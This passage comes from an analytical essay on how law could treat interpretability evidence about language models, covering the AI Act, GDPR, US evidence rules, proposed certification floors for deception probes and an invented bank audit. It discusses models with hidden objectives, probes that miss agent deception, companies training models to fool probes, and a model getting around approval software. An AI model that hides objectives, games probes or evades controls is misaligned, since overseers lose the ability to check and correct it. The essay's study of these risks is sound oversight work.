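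This phrase makes more sense for a system with a few meaningful settings, such as the weight a credit score gives to income, than for a language model. It could be read as requiring an account of the model's internals, especially if "parameters" means the model's weights, as it does in the Act's definition of training data. But no provider could describe the relevance of each of 400 billion weights, and listing them would not explain the model's general logic. A language model's provider could plausibly describe the architecture, the training method and the most important inputs.

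The wording about optimisation also covers only what the designers intended the system to optimise for, which may differ from what the model learned to pursue. A provider could truthfully say that it trained the model to predict text and then to produce answers that people rated highly, whether or not the model had acquired a hidden objective.

Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures to help users interpret its output. The provider must therefore assess its own interpretation tools, but point 2(e) sets no method or minimum result. Point 2(g) requires far more detail about ordinary testing, including the data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and signed and dated test reports. A provider that relied on interpretability evidence could include it in the same documentation.

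Under the Act, an independent organisation known as a notified body checks some high-risk systems for compliance before they go on sale. It can require more evidence or carry out its own tests. It can also get access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters, but only after all other reasonable ways of checking have failed. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without a notified body.

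The 2026 amendments strengthened supervision after sale by adding Article 75a, which lets the European Commission's AI Office appoint independent auditors and order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explanations of them. These powers apply to finished systems, unlike the power under Article 92 to evaluate general-purpose models. They cover most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those in the largest online platforms and search engines. They would not normally cover a hiring tool that a small firm builds on another company's model.

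The AI Office could use this power to demand an explanation of a model's internal workings, such as how removing gender information from a hiring model's activations affects its output. But Article 75a does not define "explanations", so the Office would have to specify what it wanted and decide whether the answer was good enough.

### When an explanation becomes evidence in court

An auditor who testifies in an American federal court has to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling the expert must show that four things are more likely than not true:

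- The testimony will help the judge or jury.
- It rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- It reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions a judge can use to assess the reliability of expert testimony. They include whether the method can be tested, whether it has undergone peer review, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and how widely experts accept it. The list is flexible, and no single answer is decisive.

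Internal evidence would meet some legal criteria better than others. Other researchers can test a claim that removing a feature changes a model's decisions, and many of the methods have appeared in published research. But there are no agreed standards for choosing a dictionary or finding a circuit, and experts disagree about what SAE features represent. Whether an auditor can measure the error rate depends on the claim. An auditor could measure how often a gender feature misses CVs that indicate gender, for instance, but not how often a "deception" feature misses hidden objectives that arise naturally, because there are no confirmed examples.

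Rule 702 does not require internal evidence either. An expert who changed the names on thousands of CVs and compared the model's decisions could testify about discrimination without examining its activations. Such a test would probably face fewer objections than one based on SAE features, because a judge can understand it easily and another expert can repeat it with ordinary access to the model.

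The rule is less clear when someone offers an AI system's output without an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that existing rules mostly work, but that none squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

A proposed Rule 707 would extend the requirements of Rule 702 to such output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, revised the proposal in May 2026 after mixed public comments. Under the new draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof.

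The draft's explanatory note says that when nobody can explain a system's reasoning, judges should in most cases find that the party has failed to show that the system is reliable. But the party could overcome this without explaining the system's internals, by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

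The note also tells judges to consider whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, whether independent organisations have evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to it. These questions would be useful for interpretability evidence too, because they concern whether outsiders can check a result.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee that oversees the drafting decided in June 2026 to send the proposal back for further study instead of acting on it. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission from LCJ, a group that campaigns on court rules, describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are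 "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

### No numerical test of faithfulness

The table compares what each provision requires. A company or expert could offer internal evidence under every provision, but could comply with most of them without it.

| Provision | Who receives the explanation | What it must contain | Is an account of the internals necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
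| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Person affected | The procedure and principles actually applied | No, a counterfactual may be enough |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Person refused credit | The specific principal reasons | No, if the lender can identify the actual reasons another way |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
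| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisation using the system | Information for interpreting and using the output | No |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(c) | Person overseeing the system | Whatever enables correct interpretation of the output | No, though interpretability tools are one option |
| AI Act, Annex IV, points 2(b) and 2(e) | Authority or notified body | General logic, design choices and an assessment of oversight measures | Probably not, though "relevance of the different parameters" is ambiguous |
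| Rule 702 | Court | Testimony based on reliable methods, reliably applied | No, if another reliable method supports the testimony |

None of these provisions sets a numerical test of faithfulness, such as a minimum share of a model's behaviour that an explanation must reproduce. Several contain numbers or refer to measurements, but for other purposes. The AI Act requires providers to declare a system's accuracy but sets no general minimum. Regulation B's commentary gives a calculation for choosing reasons but sets no score they must reach. *Daubert* mentions error rates but sets no acceptable rate. The "more likely than not" standard in Rule 702 is about how sure the judge must be that a method is reliable, not how accurately the method must describe a model.

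The laws require explanations to be true. The Court of Justice refers to the principles "actually applied", and Regulation B's commentary refers to the factors "actually considered". Neither provides a test of whether an explanation is true in that sense. European technical standards could eventually provide one for the AI Act, but delays in preparing them were one reason the rules on high-risk systems were postponed.

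### Whether the openness is a defect

Critics could point out that this openness lets a company choose the most flattering explanation. Competent analysts can reach conflicting conclusions about the same model, as the August 2026 experiment on GPT-2 showed, and Annex IV gives an authority no basis for choosing between them. Enforcement is also slow without a clear test. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice, even though the score the agency sent her plainly contradicted the refusal. An explanation with a less obvious error might never have attracted attention.

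The case for leaving the law open is that people usually need something simpler than a faithful account of a model's computation. CK needed to know why a company had refused her a €10 contract and whether she could do anything about it. A counterfactual would have told her, and a court could have tested it by rerunning the assessment. If the law required a minimum faithfulness score for every explanation, companies might replace such statements with technical reports that few applicants could understand. A minimum score would also be premature because the same circuit's score can vary greatly with the ablation rule and even the order of averaging.

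The case for openness is stronger for the person affected. A short explanation they can understand and test is more useful to them than a detailed one they have to take on trust. The same is true for most recruiters, who need to know when a model's scores are reliable more than they need to know how it computes them.

Authorities have the expertise to examine technical evidence and the duty to check what companies tell everyone else, so the argument doesn't extend to them. They may also have to assess claims that no counterfactual can settle, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. If a provider supports such a claim with a list of inactive features, the current rules allow the authority to ask for more evidence but don't specify what would be enough.

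## What a legal standard for internal evidence could require

Legislators could specify what counts as enough internal evidence by prescribing the method a company must use, setting the test results it must achieve, or requiring it to disclose how much its conclusion depends on its analyst's choices.

### Prescribing the method

If every company had to use the same metric, ablation rule and threshold, an authority could compare filings and a second auditor could repeat each analysis exactly. Lan and colleagues have started work on such rules. They want researchers to write audit guidelines together on an open platform and revise them as replications and failed experiments are reported. In their draft examples, an auditor would follow a probe with an intervention, measure how many relevant cases a sparse feature misses, and repeat a circuit analysis with other prompts, seeds and metrics.

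They also describe an imaginary audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks from patients' descriptions. Researchers claim to have found the components responsible for the flagging by using activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt into another and measures how far this restores the original answer. The auditors check the prompts, rerun part of the experiment and get similar results. They then notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the answer "urgent".

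Suppose a component raises the probability of "urgent" from 20% to 40%, but also raises the probability of "not urgent" from 20% to 40%, at the expense of other words. The component makes the model more likely to give one of the two answers, but doesn't affect which one. When the auditors compare the two answers' scores, they find that several components that had looked important have little effect, so they reject the conclusion.

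A binding method would have to get such details right in advance, and a committee could easily standardise the wrong one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), the August experiment on GPT-2, found that the choice of metric explained less than 1% of the variation in circuit size but affected the final statement more than any other choice. A committee that looked only at the circuits would probably standardise the ablation rule, which would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

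Lan and colleagues want "guides, not doctrines", and say nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. Their guidelines would therefore work better as a checklist for auditors than as a statute.

### Prescribing the results

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which a company has to reach fixed scores. It has six elements:

1. **A decidable claim.** The company states that the model reliably does something in a defined context, such as refusing detailed help with making biological weapons. The verifier must be able to decide whether the claim holds on test cases that the verifier controls.
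2. **Three lines of evidence.** Besides ordinary refusal rates, the company supplies a linear probe that predicts whether a prompt calls for the behaviour, an intervention showing which components the behaviour depends on, and a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training.
3. **Floors set in advance.** The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95. Removing the components must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the before-and-after difference must be positive. The company and the verifier can agree on stricter floors but not looser ones.
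4. **Reproduction in a secure enclave.** The verifier repeats each line of evidence without seeing the weights.
5. **A compute limit.** Both sides agree on it beforehand, for example the equivalent of one day on an H100 processor. This stops the verifier from searching indefinitely for a failure.
6. **Publication whatever the result.** The verifier reports whether the evidence reproduced fully, partly or not at all.

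Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller interventions feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They call it aspirational to run full interventions on models above 405 billion parameters or to make comparisons that need a copy of the model from before safety training.

The first element excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective, which is the hardest claim to establish without internal evidence. Nobody has test cases that can settle it, so a company could not submit it to the pilot, even though Seth and Sankarapu list it among the claims that need internal evidence.

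### Where the floors come from

The probe floor is based on a single study of deception detection, in which every AUROC was above the floor. Later results vary much more. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), five deception probes scored between 0.57 and 0.72 on data unlike their training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe scored 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61 on three kinds of deception it wasn't trained on. Even probes trained on those kinds scored only 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87.

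A probe can also meet the floor and still miss most deception. One probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting when an AI agent had falsified something. With a false alarm rate of 1% on neutral turns, it detected 18.9% of the agent's dishonest runs. With a rate of 2%, it detected 56.8%.

Whether a probe passes depends heavily on who writes the test scenarios. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that 70.6% of the variation in probe performance came from the choice of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive training examples. They recommend building a separate probe for each defined threat. A better standard would set a minimum catch rate, at a stated false-positive rate, for each kind of deception covered by the claim being certified.

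Seth and Sankarapu give no source for the floor of 1.5 standard deviations and do not define the distribution it refers to. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the company measures this on batches of 25 prompts, the standard deviation between batches is 6 percentage points, so the floor is a change of 9 points. With batches of 2,500 prompts, the floor falls to 0.9 points.

A company can also pass by chance. If it tries 20 components that have no effect, and its measurements vary randomly along a bell curve, there is a 75% chance that at least one exceeds 1.5 standard deviations. The before-and-after floor is even weaker, because random variation makes about half of all differences positive when nothing has changed.

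### Whether the three lines are independent

Seth and Sankarapu require three lines of evidence because any single technique can mislead, and they expect agreement among independent lines to be more convincing. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, compare combining lines of evidence to installing two different versions of a program, so that one can work when the other fails. The benefit depends on the versions failing for different reasons, and *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) notes that diverse evidence is not necessarily independent.

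The verifier runs the company's code for all three lines of evidence in the pilot, the company may use the same prompts throughout, and the before-and-after comparison can track the same direction that the probe found. If every harmful prompt in the test contains the word "pathogen", the probe may detect the word, the intervention may disable the components that process it, and the comparison may show that safety training made the model more sensitive to it. All three would then agree without showing that the model recognises dangerous requests that don't contain the word.

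If three independent lines of evidence each have a 10% chance of supporting a false claim, all three will support it 0.1% of the time. But if half of that 10% comes from a shared flaw in the prompts, all three will support it about 5% of the time. A standard that relies on several lines of evidence should therefore require separate prompts for each, and preferably separate teams.

### Disclosing the choices

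Under Mahale's filability criterion, a company runs every defensible setting and reports what share supports its statement. The criterion does not prescribe a method or a score for the model. Simplifying the statement did not make it pass for GPT-2. Even the simplest version written for an affected person, which could take only two forms, differed in 39.5% of pairs, when two equally common forms would differ in about 50%. Mahale says the calculation takes little computation compared with finding the circuits, but disclosure requires the company to find many circuits. The experiment ran 1,320 searches, whereas a company that discloses nothing needs only one.

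Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, also want researchers who make a causal claim to say so, name the strategy that justifies it, list the strategy's assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if those assumptions failed. For instance, a claim that an SAE feature causes a decision assumes that the dictionary matches the directions the model uses. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section listing such assumptions, but they chose the papers deliberately, so the result does not show how common the omission is.

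If an authority relied on disclosure alone, companies could fill the required sections with standard wording that reveals nothing, as Lin and Liu acknowledge. The authority could guard against this by combining the three designs. It could require disclosure for every internal claim, keep minimum controls in a technical annex that experts revise regularly, and set numerical floors only where someone has measured error rates for that kind of claim.

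### Private certification

Buyers and insurers could ask for internal evidence before any law requires it. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, argue that such evidence could support private audits, certificates, insurance and purchasing contracts. A certifier could repeat a standard intervention on each new version of a model, an insurer could assess how robust its safety-critical circuits are, and a buyer could demand a record that traces each important decision to a circuit. They want developers to build models for this purpose, with separable parts and permanent logs.

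Contracts are easier to change than laws, so they would be a good place to learn which tests are useful. An insurer loses money if it accepts bad evidence, so it has a reason to be sceptical. But it would need data linking a circuit's properties to actual losses, and Sengupta and colleagues do not supply any. A certifier paid by the companies it certifies has much less reason to be strict. The demand for circuit-level records also looks premature while different defensible settings produce contradictory circuits for the same model.

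### A bank's claim about credit refusals

A bank might want to certify that ethnicity does not drive its language model's decisions. The closest real test is in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity. They gave 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Google's Gemma 3 12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or a typically White name. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names, and its decisions differed in just 22 pairs.

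Tripathy and Buckmann then computed the average difference between the two groups' activations. They multiplied this difference by up to 40 and added it to the activations for 32 approved applications with White names. In some middle layers, the largest edit turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Yet they found no features related to race when they searched SAEs at four layers. A bank using this model could truthfully report finding no such features, even though the model held racial information that could change its decisions.

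The experiment does not show that race affects the model's ordinary decisions. The original difference was about 1% of the size of an activation, and the largest edit scaled it up to about 40%. As a control, the researchers used differences between names of the same race. These reversed far fewer decisions, but they were also much smaller, which may explain part of the contrast. The researchers suggest that regulators require vendors to show that adding race-related differences does not systematically alter outcomes. For a claim about what drives refusals, removing the information is a better test, because it shows what the model would decide without it.

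The bank and figures in this example are invented. The bank's draft claim is that "ethnicity-linked features do not drive our model's credit refusals". Nobody can test this until the bank defines "drive", so the bank and its auditor restate the claim as "removing ethnicity-linked information from the model's activations would reverse fewer than 1% of refusals". The claim covers one version of the model with one prompt, personal loans of up to €25,000, and the country's two largest ethnic groups.

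The bank does not record ethnicity. Lenders can estimate it from surnames and neighbourhoods, the kind of data used in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), but the estimates will sometimes be wrong. The auditor instead writes pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or only in the neighbourhood. Neighbourhoods matter because, as *From Ethical Declarations to Provable Independence* (2025) points out, unequal lending often arises from details that correlate with a protected characteristic.

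Before running any tests, the auditor declares 36 combinations of settings. They consist of three ways to find the ethnicity-linked information (SAE features from either of two seeds, or a direction computed from the labelled pairs), two kinds of pair (names or neighbourhoods), three layers and two removal rules. The auditor then applies each combination to 4,000 past refusals. The results for names are:

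| Test | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|
| Changing the name on the application, with no internal edit | 0.5% |
| Removing name-based information (highest of 18 combinations) | 0.6% |
| Removing unrelated information of similar magnitude | 0.4% |
| The same removal in a copy of the model trained to discriminate | 31% |

A rate of 0.6% is 24 refusals out of 4,000, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.85%. The biased copy shows that the test can detect discrimination, although bias that arose naturally might be harder to find. Such copies need little training. Tripathy and Buckmann made Gemma discriminate by training fewer than 6,000 parameters on 500 pairs of applications.

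Changing the names is the simpler test and supports most of the claim by itself. The internal test adds some protection against clues the auditor did not think to change, such as a cultural association mentioned in a covering letter.

In the neighbourhood results, all 12 combinations that use SAE features support the claim, but all six that use the labelled direction reverse between 2% and 3% of refusals. Overall, 30 of the 36 combinations (83%) support the claim, so it fails if the authority allows no more than 10% to fail to support it. An auditor who had used only SAEs would have missed this problem. The labelled direction might represent ethnicity or something else that varies by neighbourhood, such as house prices, so the auditor cannot say what caused the reversals.

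The auditor therefore certifies only the part about names, and must state in the certificate what was left out. Otherwise the bank could turn any failure into a pass by narrowing its claim. A second auditor repeats the name tests in a secure enclave and gets the same results. The removal reverses 11 of 2,000 new refusals, few enough to show with 95% confidence that the reversal rate is below 1%.

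*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other physical systems, recommends that evidence for a system state which changes call for new tests. The auditor follows this advice and signs:

> In tests of this model version and prompt on personal loans of up to €25,000, removing name-based ethnicity information reversed fewer than 1% of refusals (95% confidence). The same test detected a copy of the model trained to discriminate. Removing neighbourhood-based information reversed up to 3% of refusals under some settings, and we could not establish why. We do not certify that the model is free of ethnic bias. This certificate expires after 12 months, or earlier if the model, prompt, numerical precision or loan product changes.

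A refused applicant needs a different document. It states that the bank refused her mainly because her debt payments take up 52% of her income, and that the model would have approved the same application at 40%. The bank establishes this by rerunning her application with lower debts. The bank should not cite the certificate as proof that it treated her fairly, because her refusal could be among the small share that ethnicity did affect. The bank can check whether it was by rerunning her application with other names and neighbourhoods, and if the neighbourhood changes the decision, it has to tell her.

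### Objections to setting a standard

A legal standard could lock in immature methods. A rule written in 2024 might well have required SAEs, shortly before researchers found that simple probes often work better. Lan and colleagues argue that general techniques such as activation patching will last even as particular tools change. Their argument is only partly convincing, because researchers still disagree about details of patching, such as what should replace a removed signal. The law could avoid the problem by specifying the question and the controls and letting the company justify its method. In the bank's case, testing on the biased copy would reveal a poor method whatever tool the auditor used.

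Companies may also train their models to pass the tests. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a company could train a model to have an internal signal that a probe reads easily, even if the signal plays no part in the model's real decisions. They think three lines of evidence make this harder. It would be harder still if the auditor trained new probes and wrote new prompts after the company had fixed the weights, because the company could not train against those exact tests. It could still train against tests of the same kind, so a standard that never changed would become less informative over time.

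The most serious objection is that certificates would lend authority to weak evidence. Sengupta and colleagues call this risk "explanation theater", and Seth and Sankarapu consider it the strongest objection to their own pilot. A reader who sees that a probe reproduced at 0.95 may assume someone has verified the property itself. It would help to publish failed reproductions and to state on each certificate what the auditor did not establish, but a bank's customers will probably remember only that the model passed. If a test has no measured detection rate for the behaviour in question, an authority should accept it as background information and not as grounds for a certificate.

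Cost is an easier problem. Sengupta and colleagues expect expertise to concentrate in well-funded organisations, and a small lender could not run hundreds of circuit searches. It may not need to, because it could answer most questions about discrimination by changing the names and neighbourhoods in its applications and comparing the model's decisions. The law could require internal evidence only from companies that make claims about a model's internals, and the developer of a widely used model could produce that evidence once for all its customers. Each lender would still have to test the model with its own prompt and applicants.

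### Asking developers to prove less

Legislators could also narrow what they ask developers to prove. Seth and Sankarapu recommend holding claims of absence to a different standard from claims that behavioural tests can settle. If their pilot can't make internal evidence reproducible, they would rather governments narrowed the claims than accepted weak evidence for them. They would substantially revise their position if two or three years of pilots showed that internal tests distinguish safe models from sophisticated misaligned ones no better than well-designed behavioural tests do.

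A narrower law could require limits on what a model can do instead of proof about its goals. For example, a bank could show that its model cannot approve a loan or move money without a signed instruction from an employee, and an auditor could check this by examining ordinary software. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such controls can limit harm whether or not the model is misaligned. The controls could still fail if an employee who approves hundreds of recommendations a day stops reading them, or if a capable model finds a way around the software.

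Under a narrower law, companies could be more honest in their certificates, because they would no longer have to claim things that nobody can verify. But hidden objectives would be no less likely, so a government that stopped requiring developers to rule them out would still have to decide how much access and authority to allow a model that might have one.
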